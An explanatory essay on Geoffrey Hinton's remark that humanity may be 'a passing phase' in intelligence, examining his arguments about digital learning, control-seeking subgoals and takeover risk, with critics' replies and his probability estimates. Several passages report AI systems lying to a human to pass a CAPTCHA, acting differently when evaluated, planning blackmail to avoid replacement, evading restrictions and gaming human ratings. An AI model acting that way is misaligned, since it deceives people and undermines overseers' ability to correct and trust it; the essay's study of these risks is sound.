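# Geoffrey Hinton's remark that humanity may be "a passing phase" in the evolution of intelligence

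## What Hinton said in May 2023 and how far the claim goes

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most current artificial intelligence (AI). Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. On 3 May 2023, two days after The New York Times reported that he was leaving Google, Hinton told the EmTech Digital conference that it was "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Both people who dread that prospect and people who would welcome it have since quoted the sentence. The meaning of his claim depends heavily on the words "quite conceivable" and on the question he was answering.

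Hinton received his doctorate from Edinburgh in 1978 and spent most of his career at the University of Toronto. *Romanes Lecture* (University of Oxford, 2024) lists him among the researchers who introduced backpropagation, the procedure now used to train nearly all neural networks. According to the biography in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?*, Google acquired his start-up in 2013, and he worked for the company until 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

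Hinton had several reasons for leaving Google. According to Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, a machine transcript of the EmTech session, he first cited his age: he was 75, his memory was worse, and he forgot to do things when he programmed. He had also changed his mind about digital intelligence. For decades he had assumed that computer models were inferior to the brain and would improve as they came to resemble it. In early 2023 he concluded that they might be the better design, chiefly because exact copies of one model can pool what they learn. He also wanted to speak freely. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the British magazine The Spectator, that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself. He wanted to praise Google's caution too, and thought the praise would be more credible from outside. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of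 AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, wrote that Hinton had resigned "specifically" to share his concerns. But a year later, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton said he had decided to retire at 75 anyway and that the dangers of AI were "another reason".

### Neural networks and weights

A neural network consists of simple units in layers, with connections from one layer to the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in another. Hinton explained the idea to the EmTech audience using a program that spots birds. A colour image 100 pixels wide and 100 high is 30,000 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. A unit in the first layer might have large positive weights to one column of pixels and large negative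 weights to the column beside it. The two effects cancel when the columns are equally bright, but the unit switches on when only the first is bright, so it detects an edge. In the next layer, one unit might respond to two edges that meet at a sharp angle, which could be a beak, and another to a ring of edges, which could be an eye or, Hinton added, a knob on a fridge. A unit in a higher layer responds to a beak and an eye in the right positions.

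Nobody could set all those weights by hand. Backpropagation starts with random weights, so a network shown a picture of a bird might give a probability of 0.5 that the picture shows a bird. The right answer is 1. The algorithm works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease in each weight would reduce it. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that helps, which raises the output to, say, 0.501, and repeats the process over many pictures. Language models such as GPT-4, the OpenAI system that most impressed Hinton that spring, learn in the same way, but their task is to predict the next piece of a text.

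Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights. These are only numbers, so an engineer can save them, load them onto another compatible machine, and run the same network again.

### The exchange at EmTech Digital

The conference listing, MIT Technology Review's *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), schedules the session for half an hour on the afternoon of Wednesday 3 May. Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, interviewed Hinton, who joined by video link. Coconote's transcript has the usual speech-recognition errors ("of All" where Hinton evidently said "evolve"), but the order of the conversation is clear.

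Before making the remark, Hinton argued that digital systems can learn far more than people can, and that much smarter ones would manipulate us as easily as a parent manipulates a two-year-old by offering him peas or cauliflower, when the child does not realise he could refuse both. Heaven asked why engineers could not build in guard rails. Hinton asked him to imagine the two-year-old making rules for his father, who would find a way to live with the rules and still go where he wanted. Heaven then objected that the machines would need motives of their own. Hinton called this a very good point, since evolution gave people goals they cannot switch off, such as avoiding injury, and AI systems have no such history. But he worried that someone would let them create subgoals, which are goals adopted as a means to another goal, and that such a system would soon learn that more control helps with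 almost everything.

Heaven then asked what worst-case scenario Hinton thought "conceivable". Hinton repeated the word in his answer and added "quite". To a British speaker, "quite conceivable" is stronger than "just about conceivable", but it is still a statement about what could happen. A person could have given that answer whether they put the chance of replacement at 2 per cent or 90 per cent.

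Hinton then explained why humanity would be a phase. He said digital intelligence could not have evolved directly, because it needs too much energy and too much careful fabrication. Biological intelligence had to evolve first and then build it. Digital intelligence, he said, can absorb everything people ever wrote, which he thought ChatGPT was already doing rather slowly, and can then get direct experience of the world and learn much faster. "It may keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running", he said, and after that, "maybe not". Of his claims here about the fate of humans, only the claim that biology had to come first has no "may" or "maybe". That claim also explains the word "phase", because it makes people the stage between natural selection and machines. Hinton was using "evolution" loosely, since a minute earlier he had pointed out that digital intelligences did not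 evolve and that "we made them".

Hinton then joked about the good news, which was that we had worked out how to build immortal beings. If a network's hardware fails, the network can run again on other hardware as long as someone has kept the weights. "We've got immortality", he said, but "it's not for us". He mentioned Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who hopes to live for ever, and said he thought it a very bad idea for old white men to be immortal. When Heaven suggested running off the stage to start unplugging computers, Hinton echoed HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and said he was afraid we couldn't do that.

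Press accounts kept different amounts of this. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, an article for MIT's business school, introduced the quotation with "At worst" and left "quite conceivable" inside it, so her readers could tell what Heaven had asked and how strong Hinton's claim was. The trade magazine Computerworld put the "passing phase" in its headline and dropped "quite conceivable", which turned an answer about the worst case into a flat statement. WebJosh's *Canadian artificial intelligence leader Geoffrey Hinton piles on fears of computer takeover*, a repost of a news analysis, went further. It reported him as telling the conference that AI would "soon" supplant humans, and cited his words "I think it's serious and fairly close". In the transcript those words describe the existential risk, which can be close without the disaster being probable.

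### Possible, likely, inevitable, desirable

These accounts mix up the claims that replacement is possible, likely, inevitable and desirable. It is possible if nothing we know rules it out, likely if it is more probable than not, and inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone does. Calling it desirable is a judgement about whether the outcome would be good, which no estimate of the odds can settle.

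How far the claim goes also depends on which outcome is called possible or likely, replacement or loss of control. Replacement means that digital intelligence takes humanity's place and humans are gone. Loss of control means that AI systems, rather than humans, decide what happens, and people could live through that for a long time, well or badly. Hinton's EmTech answer describes loss of control first, with replacement coming "after that", if it comes. People who are still minding the power stations have lost control but have not been replaced.

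Hinton said similar things on other occasions. In March 2023, before he left Google, CBS News asked him about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, and Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes his reply. Lazarus met him at his home in north London ten minutes after The New York Times broke the news of his departure, so "We may be history" dates from 1 May, two days before EmTech, although the magazine's issue is dated 6 May. An American reprint, The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, appeared in a June edition, so the quotation is sometimes given a later date. Goodyear's *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* covers his interview with the Canadian broadcaster CBC, which took place on the same day as EmTech. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from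 scholars, students during academic talk* covers a lecture that October. In February 2024 he gave the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture at Oxford, and spoke beforehand to a Financial Times columnist, whose article was reposted by Today in the Markets.

| Date | Source | Hinton's own words | What he asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Smithsonian magazine | "It's not inconceivable" | Human extinction is possible |
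| 1 May 2023 | Lazarus | "We may be history" | Replacement is possible |
| 3 May 2023 | Coconote | "quite conceivable"; "a passing phase" | Replacement is possible |
| 3 May 2023 | Goodyear | "conceivable"; "It would mean the end of people" | Loss of control is possible, and replacement would follow |
| 27 October 2023 | University of Toronto | "My guess is that they will take over"; "just a passing stage"; "my best guess and I hope I'm wrong" | Loss of control is his best guess; whether humans survive is less clear |
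| February 2024 | Today in the Markets | "a 10 per cent chance" | Extinction within 20 years is possible but improbable |

In the Toronto lecture, Hinton went beyond saying that the outcome was possible. The word "likely", however, came from the university's reporter, who wrote that humanity was likely "just a passing stage", with "likely" outside the quotation marks. The paraphrase is reasonable because Hinton's phrase "my best guess" does express a view about the odds, but a best guess is only the outcome someone finds most probable, and it may have less than an even chance. Hinton's verb was "take over", which describes control. In his abstract for the lecture, which the Lifeboat Foundation reprinted, he also wrote only about control and made it conditional, saying that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, it is "unlikely that we could stop it". His May and October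 statements may differ partly because Heaven had asked for the worst case in May, whereas Hinton was giving his own conclusion in Toronto.

The Romanes Lecture had the same title as the Toronto one, "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?", and three publications reported Hinton's answer differently. The Financial Times columnist wrote "almost certainly, yes". *We might be doomed, but it's not a new idea*, in Oxford's alumni magazine, also reported a yes, but only that digital intelligence "may" replace the biological kind. Noema, an American magazine, took his basic claim to be that digital computation "will one day prevail". None of these phrases is a quotation from Hinton. That week he told the columnist there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. That figure is hard to reconcile with "almost certainly" unless the near-certainty is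 about machines becoming more intelligent than people, or about a much longer period.

Hinton had given Lazarus a higher number, 50 per cent, but only when pressed. He explained, in what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal, that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little about them should say 50 per cent. This rule expresses ignorance, so the number carries little weight as a forecast, and it depends on how one divides up the future. With three outcomes (humans in charge, humans alive but not in charge, humans gone), the same rule gives each a one-in-three chance.

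Hinton does not call replacement inevitable in any of the wordings in the table. At EmTech he said competition between companies and between countries made it "inevitable" that someone would build the technology, and he thought it naive to expect a halt. He came closest to calling replacement itself inevitable on 1 May, when he told Lazarus that digital intelligence might be a much better form of intelligence and that "If it is, it'll replace us". He had not settled whether it was better. He also did not call replacement desirable, and he hoped he was wrong.

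His later proposals also assume that the outcome is open. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 he suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct" so that it would protect people as a mother protects a baby. Two years earlier, he had told Lazarus that a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, but that the gap in intelligence was much smaller than it would be between people and advanced AI.

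## Why Hinton thinks digital intelligence could replace biological intelligence

Hinton set out the reasoning behind the remark in a series of lectures, above all "Two Paths to Intelligence", which he gave at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, and the Romanes Lecture of February 2024. The argument has five premises:

1. Engineers can copy a digital model's knowledge exactly, so the knowledge outlives any one machine.
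2. Copies of a model can learn from different data and pool what they learn.
3. Backpropagation may pack more knowledge into fewer connections than the brain does.
4. A capable system with goals will adopt control as a subgoal, because control helps with almost any goal.
5. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

The first three premises concern learning, and they support the conclusion that digital intelligence "may soon be much more intelligent than us". Hinton's Cambridge abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), ends with that conclusion. He had already talked about control at EmTech, and that autumn he added a sentence on it to his abstract for a lecture at MIT. His colleagues most dispute the premises about control.

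### Mortal computation

Hinton reached this view while working, in his last years at Google, on computers that would be more like brains. An ordinary computer stores a network's weights as numbers, separately from the circuits that do the arithmetic, whereas in a brain the strength of a connection is a physical property of the connection itself. Hinton wanted chips that worked like the brain and learned by changing how easily current flowed through each connection. He told Rothman (2023), in the New Yorker profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that such chips could cut the power needed from a megawatt to thirty watts.

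A digital program has to run identically on every machine, so digital chips need precise manufacturing and enough power to keep every 1 distinct from every 0. An analog chip could need less of both because it wouldn't have to behave exactly like other chips. The learning procedure would fit the weights to the quirks of that chip's components and make use of them, but the same weights would be useless on a chip with different quirks. When the chip fails, its knowledge is lost, which is why Hinton calls this mortal computation.

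A mortal computer could still teach a successor, which would adjust itself until its outputs matched the older machine's. In distillation, a related technique for ordinary networks, the teacher network passes on its probabilities for other answers as well as the right one. Hinton compared it to an art teacher telling a pupil that a painting is a Titian but that parts of it look like a Raphael, which teaches the pupil more than the name alone. But he describes education as "a slow and painful process", and people have no faster way to pass on what they know.

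The same trade-off lies behind his claim at EmTech that biology had to come first. Natural selection can build only on things that already survive and reproduce. A brain made of variable, low-power cells could develop in small steps from simpler nervous systems, and it can run on the energy in food. A digital computer is useless until someone has designed it and built a factory to make it. This is plausible, though evolution can produce very accurate copying. Cells store their genes in a four-letter code and copy them with few errors, using little energy. But evolution has never produced an animal that can copy what another animal has learned directly into its own brain.

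### Copies that pool what they learn

Few people dispute that digital knowledge can outlive its hardware, as long as someone keeps the file and supplies compatible chips and electricity. Writing already gives some of the same durability to human knowledge, but only to the part that people can put into words.

The argument depends more on pooling. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model with a trillion weights start out identical. Each copy processes a different batch of text and calculates a small change to each of its weights. For a particular weight, one copy might calculate an increase of 0.002 and another a decrease of 0.001. The computers average the 10,000 changes to each weight and apply the averages to every copy. The copies are then identical again, and each has learned from all 10,000 batches after processing only one. In the simplest form of training, the result is the same as if one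 copy had gone through all the batches before changing its weights.

Hinton has given estimates for both sides of the comparison with speech. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an extract from a podcast, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they average. Stellar Moments, a website that summarises talks, gives his figure for a sentence as roughly 100 bits, from a lecture at Queen's University in Canada. The sum is then:

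1,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 10,000,000,000 sentences

So one copy sends as many bits in one step as ten billion sentences contain. Assuming a sentence takes five seconds to say, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 1,600 years to match that. All 10,000 copies together send 10,000 trillion bits. Hinton's figure allows about one bit per weight. If the computers sent each change as a 16-bit number, a common format, every total would be 16 times larger. Hinton put the digital advantage at a factor of billions at Queen's, but at a factor of millions in the abstract for the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, so the ratio is best read as an illustration.

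It also compares how much information each channel carries, which is different from how much anyone learns. If each batch contains a million words in twenty-word sentences, then at 100 bits a sentence the text holds only five million bits. Copies that start out identical can learn from one another's changes only what was in the text, so most of the trillion bits are redundant. The copies could send one another the text instead, but then each would have to process all of it. Pooling their changes saves them that work. In Hinton's analogy at Queen's, a thousand students take one course each, and after a few years they all know the content of all thousand.

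That is an enormous advantage, and Hinton says it is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. But it applies mainly to training. Rothman contrasted brains, which learn continuously, with models that companies train once and then release. If a released model's weights stay fixed, its copies can't share what they come across in conversations this way.

### More knowledge in fewer connections

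Hinton also suspects that backpropagation is a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses. As evidence, he told CBS interviewer Scott Pelley in 2023 that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do" (quoted in Digital Scholarship).

The figure for the brain is a common round estimate. The figure for chatbots was less certain, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model. A bigger difficulty is comparing the two kinds of connection, since a weight is one number and a synapse is a living structure with its own chemistry. Much of the brain also does things a chatbot does not, such as keeping a body upright. A test of facts found in text favours the system that has processed most of the text. Yann LeCun, Hinton's former collaborator and at the time Meta's head of AI,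 told Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in twenty hours.

Hinton later qualified the comparison. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, asked him whether brains and language models learn in the same way, he called it "a huge open question". The largest models, he said, have trillions of examples and about a trillion connections, so they must fit a lot of experience into relatively few connections. A person lives for about two billion seconds and has some 50,000 connections for each second. Brains therefore have many connections and very little experience, and the two are "solving somewhat different problems". If that is right, the fact that a chatbot stores more facts per connection does not show that its learning procedure is better, because a brain that used many connections to learn quickly from few examples would also store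 fewer facts per connection.

In the Cambridge abstract, Hinton made the narrower claim that backpropagation scales better than "any procedure yet found for analog hardware". That compares it with procedures that researchers have invented, and nobody knows which one the brain uses, so the evidence supports only the premise that backpropagation may learn better than the brain. The argument could hold without that premise, because pooling can give a machine far more experience than any person has, even if the machine learns less from each example.

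Hinton expects AI systems to generate their own data when human data runs short. He told Mounk how AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, improved by playing against itself, and suggested that the same approach suits mathematics, where a system can make conjectures and try to prove them. In 2023 he put GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of 80 or 90, but that estimate is long out of date. By 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and according to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an online essay, he now points to their progress on Paul Erdős's conjectures. IQ was also an awkward scale for AI, because it ranks people against other people, and AI abilities are much more uneven.

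### Control as a subgoal

Greater intelligence would not by itself lead a machine to take over, but Hinton argues, as he had at EmTech, that subgoals could. He told Rothman that a system cannot be effective unless it can create its own subgoals. An agent whose job is to keep a company's website running, for example, will do it better with the administrator's password and permission to act without asking, and cannot do it at all if somebody switches it off. A machine could also gain control without physical force, and Hinton's example was that Donald Trump could "invade the Capitol, with words".

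LeCun thinks this confuses intelligence with the desire to dominate. He told Rothman that this desire "has nothing to do with intelligence" and comes from testosterone. He made the same case on a podcast in December 2025, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* quotes him as saying that being intelligent and wanting to dominate "are two different things". He argues that social animals compete for status because of their evolutionary history, and that engineers don't need to build that drive into a machine.

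Hinton accepts much of this. He wrote in his abstract that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars, because they are immortal and did not evolve. But his argument does not require them to want to dominate, since control helps achieve almost any goal, including a harmless one. Rothman thought of the spiders at Hinton's cottage, which had covered the windows with webs without wishing to dominate anything.

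That answers LeCun's point about motives, but not his other claim that it will be "relatively easy" to design AI systems whose objectives align with ours. A system also won't necessarily pursue control just because control is useful. Gaining control takes effort and may provoke the people in charge, so asking permission is often easier for a short task. Seeking control becomes more attractive when the task is long and supervision is weak. The real disagreement is over whether engineers can prevent systems from seeking control, and Hinton thinks "nobody knows the answer".

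In the Romanes Lecture, Hinton described a second way AI systems might come to seek control. According to Noema, he said that superintelligences would compete for resources, the one that grabbed the most would become the smartest, and competition would favour the most aggressive. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that machines will be more peaceful because they did not evolve, since such competition would amount to evolution. The scenario also depends on people letting many such systems compete freely.

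There is now some evidence about subgoals. *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) describes a test from early 2023 in which an AI system hired a worker online to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the system claimed to have a vision impairment. In 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research found that several models followed their evaluators' aims more closely when they had information that they were still being evaluated than they did after deployment. In a lecture in Hobart that Stellar Moments summarises, Hinton cited a model that devised a plan to blackmail an engineer when it had access to fake emails about its replacement and had information about the engineer's affair.

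Researchers designed those situations to make deception or blackmail useful. But in 2025 and 2026, agents also got around restrictions while doing ordinary assigned work. AI systems do adopt subgoals that nobody gave them, and some of those subgoals increase their access or keep them running. That supports the first half of Hinton's premise, but these cases don't show a system seeking control in general, whatever its task.

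### Whether less intelligent beings can stay in charge

Hinton usually presents his last premise as a challenge. He asked Lazarus to think of cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent, and allowed only one, a baby controlling its mother. Looser examples include the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but can make a dog bite, and the many bosses who are less clever than people who work for them.

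In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says of AI systems that do research better than people that "we will still be their boss". He expects scientists to direct AI for a long time, much as a professor directs doctoral students, though the students are meant to become independent. The comparison shows that the cleverest party need not be in command. But a professor's authority rests on funding, rules and colleagues who will enforce them, and a professor can usually follow what a student is doing. It is doubtful how far these conditions would carry over to a system that could outthink everyone in the university.

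Wright suggests how such a system might gain an advantage over people. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 correctly answered 40 per cent of classic test questions about other people's beliefs, and GPT-4 95 per cent. Other studies found language models more persuasive than people. An AI system that predicted its supervisors better than they could predict it might gain an advantage over them without using force.

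Hinton's historical evidence is thin. It comes mostly from creatures that evolved, and in none of those cases did the less intelligent party design and train the more intelligent one. The evidence is a reason to worry about control, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely humans are to lose it.

If all five premises are true, they lead to loss of control, but replacement needs a further step. Hinton joked that machines might keep people for a time to run the power stations. Once the machines no longer needed us, they would not necessarily get rid of us. For humans to disappear, the machines would have to treat us as a threat, or use land and energy that we need to live.

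### Is evolution a ladder?

Hinton told Lazarus that we may be about to reach "a new stage of evolution". Like "phase", the word "stage" suggests that evolution progresses in a set direction, an idea biologists generally reject. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in its surroundings. A large brain would be a burden to most organisms, and bacteria do very well without one. New branches of life also often live alongside older ones, as land animals do with fish. On this view, a few lineages happened to develop intelligence, and it need not move on to another form.

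This is a fair criticism of Hinton's wording, and of anyone who infers that machines will replace us because they are the next step in evolution. But his five premises do not assume that evolution follows a fixed series of steps. They are about how two kinds of system compare and which would end up in control, and they would be just as strong if human intelligence had been a fluke. His claim that biology had to come first also does not imply that digital intelligence was bound to follow, just as blacksmiths had to come before steam engines but did not make them inevitable.

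Without the view of evolution as a ladder, no general trend in nature makes replacement likely, so the case for it has to rest on Hinton's premises. Digital intelligence also wouldn't be more valuable just because it came later. So far, natural selection has had little effect on which AI systems spread. Companies choose which models to train and copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and those choices give the process whatever direction it has.

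## How the prediction fits with calls for safety research

Hinton thinks AI may replace humanity, and in 2023 he thought nobody would stop companies and governments from developing it. Yet he has spent much of his retirement urging people to work on preventing a disaster. This raises the question of what purpose safety research would serve.

Whether Hinton's prediction fits with his calls for safety research depends on what he considers unavoidable. In 2023, he believed that someone would build advanced AI whatever anyone else did. His calls for research make sense only if he rejects the further idea that AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does.

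### Fatalism about development

At EmTech, Hinton said that stopping AI development might be rational but that there was no way it would happen. He expected neither the United States nor China to give up AI, because governments wanted it for weapons. He therefore thought it "silly" to sign petitions asking for a halt. He had not signed the best known of these, a March 2023 open letter in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

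Hinton acknowledged that there had already been a kind of pause. Google had developed the key technology by 2017 and kept it from the public for several years, partly to protect its reputation. He thought this worked only because Google was the sole leader. Once OpenAI had built similar systems and Microsoft was ready to release them, Google had little choice but to follow.

Later that year, in the New Yorker profile by Rothman, Hinton contrasted "denial" with "stoicism" and compared AI to cancer, the disease that killed his second and third wives. People first want to cut a cancer out, just as they first want to stop AI, but sometimes neither is realistic. Stoicism in this sense still allows action, since a patient with an incurable cancer can choose treatments that add years or reduce pain, and will choose better after accepting the diagnosis.

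### Why the outcome is still open

Hinton said at EmTech that his one hope was for the United States and China to agree on the existential threat, as rivals had over nuclear weapons, because an AI takeover would be bad for everyone. This is consistent with his view that they will keep building AI for weapons, since their interests conflict over weapons but neither government wants to lose power to AI.

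He has also complained repeatedly that few people work on the problem. In June 2023 he told a Toronto technology conference that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for every one trying to stop it taking over. Three years later, discussing AI that cares about people, he said "nobody's putting much effort into that" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). Hinton wants governments to make companies do more and has suggested that a third of their computing power should go to safety research, requests that would make no sense if he thought the outcome was settled.

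A simple calculation shows why a gloomy forecast is compatible with research. Suppose the chance of replacement is 60 per cent if nobody does any more safety research, and 55 per cent if many people do. Replacement remains more likely than not. But with eight billion people alive, those five percentage points are worth 400 million lives on average. The general formula is:

value of research = (chance without it − chance with it) × lives at stake

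Research that cut the chance from 10 per cent to 5 would be worth as much, because its value depends only on the size of the reduction. A $100 billion programme that lowered the chance by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, at a cost of $1,250 each. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety measures. By that standard, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance by about one in a million.

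These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much a given amount of research would lower the risk. But the formula does show that research is pointless if it doesn't change the chance of replacement, whether that chance is 100 per cent or stuck at 10 per cent. People who think replacement is inevitable and people who expect alignment to take care of itself therefore have the same reason to do nothing, because both believe research would make no difference.

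Safety research could also make AI more dangerous by making it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is an example. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped to develop it as alignment research, and it then helped to turn language models into commercial products. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton and Christiano, at a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, described the method as a temporary band-aid, because a system can earn good ratings by giving answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. The risk that safety research makes AI more useful is a serious worry for anyone who hopes to slow AI down, but less serious for a fatalist about development, who expects others to build the systems at much the same speed regardless.

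### What his probability estimates measure

Hinton's "best guess" in October 2023 was that AI would take over, but the estimates journalists usually attribute to him are far below 50 per cent. In April 2025 he told CBS News that the chance of a takeover was 10 to 20 per cent, and called this a wild guess. Lichtenberg gives the same range for human extinction, as does *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), an article about Hinton's dispute with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), published by the Spanish newspaper El País, gives a much lower figure.

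| Reported | Estimate | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | "my best guess" | AI takes over | None given | University of Toronto |
| February 2024 | 10 per cent | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | Today in the Markets |
| April 2025 | 10 to 20 per cent | AI takes over | None given | CBS News |
| June 2026 | 10 to 20 per cent | Human extinction | 30 years | Lichtenberg |
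| October 2026 | 10 to 20 per cent | AI wipes out humanity | "the coming decades" | Constantin |
| October 2026 | 1 per cent | AI "will destroy us" | None given | Alpañés |

Most of the gap between the best guess and the extinction figures could exist because the best guess is about takeover, not extinction. If the chance of a takeover is 55 per cent, and the chance that it leads to extinction within 30 years is 25 per cent, the chance of extinction in that period is about 14 per cent. The best guess also had no deadline, so it could cover a takeover in 2080.

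That doesn't explain the CBS figure, which was for takeover itself. Hinton gave a better explanation in 2024, when he said he personally put the existential risk above 50 per cent. He quoted 10 to 20 per cent in public to take into account the opinions of people he respected who thought the risk was lower. By that explanation, the best guess is his own view and the published range is a compromise.

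The 1 per cent figure is harder to reconcile with his other statements. He may have meant a short period or have lowered his estimate, but in the same month he defended the higher range. Huang had said that range was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang has a point, since the range did not come from data or a model. But the bus argument needs only a rough number, and most people would refuse to board even at 1 per cent. The comparison fails because a passenger can decline to board, whereas someone who thinks AI development can't be stopped believes that everyone is already exposed to the risk and can only try to reduce it.

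### A mother and her baby

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct." He was now using parents and children as a model for survival, though at EmTech he had used them as a warning.

Hinton describes the baby as controlling its mother, because she cannot bear its crying. This control is limited, since the mother still decides where the family lives and what the baby eats, and she can overrule the baby whenever she thinks it best. His proposal therefore accepts most of what losing control involves and tries to prevent replacement. He told the conference, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

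Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, thought that comparing AI to a mother and humanity to her baby was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserved human dignity and agency. Her objection has force because babies grow up, while humanity would remain dependent under Hinton's plan. Hinton could answer that people cannot keep lasting control over something far more intelligent, but that answer relies on his least certain premise. LeCun said Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own idea of designing systems that can only pursue objectives people give them, within built-in limits. The two proposals are less alike than that suggests, because a mother does not take orders from her baby as LeCun's machines would from people.

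Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, denies that companies are creating "beings". Lichtenberg quotes his view that they are making "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of real beings. If so, a model might describe a mother's love without feeling any. But the proposal strictly requires only that a system reliably protect people, even when doing so interferes with its task, and one could test for that without settling whether the system is conscious.

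Nobody knows how to build such a system. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, and Hinton has offered few details of how engineers would do it. One suggestion is to choose training data more carefully, since nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports the example of an AI system that is given the goal of reducing carbon dioxide and might conclude that it should get rid of people. A smarter system would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, but understanding this would not make it care. Hinton thinks greater intelligence might make us safer if AI systems' main concern were our well-being, but at present their main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

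An AI system that cares about people might stop caring if it could rewrite its own code. In 2025 Hinton argued that most AI systems with a maternal instinct would not want to remove it, because they would not want us to die. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a system that cares about people will judge any change to itself partly by whether people would suffer. But it might make a change without foreseeing the effect, and a system that had lost the instinct might outcompete those that kept it. By October 2026 Hinton was less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* describes a talk in Tenerife at which he again urged developers to build in lasting concern for people, but questioned whether it would last in systems that can change their own code.

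### More optimistic, with less time

Hinton had become more hopeful between those two occasions. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety* quotes an interview, which Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* introduced in June 2026, in which he said he was more optimistic than "a year or two ago", when he "couldn't see any possibilities" for superintelligence that does not destroy us. He now saw two possibilities. Engineers might design AI that cares about people, or follow Yoshua Bengio and design systems that make predictions but cannot act.

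Bengio's approach would avoid the subgoal of gaining control by building a system that predicts but does not act. A doctor could ask it how likely a drug is to work, and it would return a probability, but it could not order the drug or stop anyone from switching it off. But someone could easily turn it into an agent with a short program that queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, and repeats. Companies would have a reason to do this because customers pay for systems that complete tasks. The approach therefore needs rules about what people may connect to the predictor, and competition would make those rules harder to maintain.

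Hinton was optimistic that a solution exists, but he has since become more worried about how little time there may be to find it. At the Toronto lecture in November 2026, Field reports, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that we do not know how to keep it under control. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The warning about the next three years in Field's headline came from Christiano, who sees a high risk of takeover in that period. Later that month, Hinton warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), though Kennedy also found him pleased that the AI company Anthropic was warning about its own technology.

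### From "silly" petitions to signing one

On 30 May 2023, less than four weeks after EmTech, Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was consistent with what he had said about petitions, because the signatories did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

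In October 2025, Hinton signed a different kind of statement. It came from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton had previously thought it silly to sign petitions for a halt. The prohibition was narrower than a halt to all AI and had conditions for ending it, but he had plainly changed his mind about whether such petitions are worth signing.

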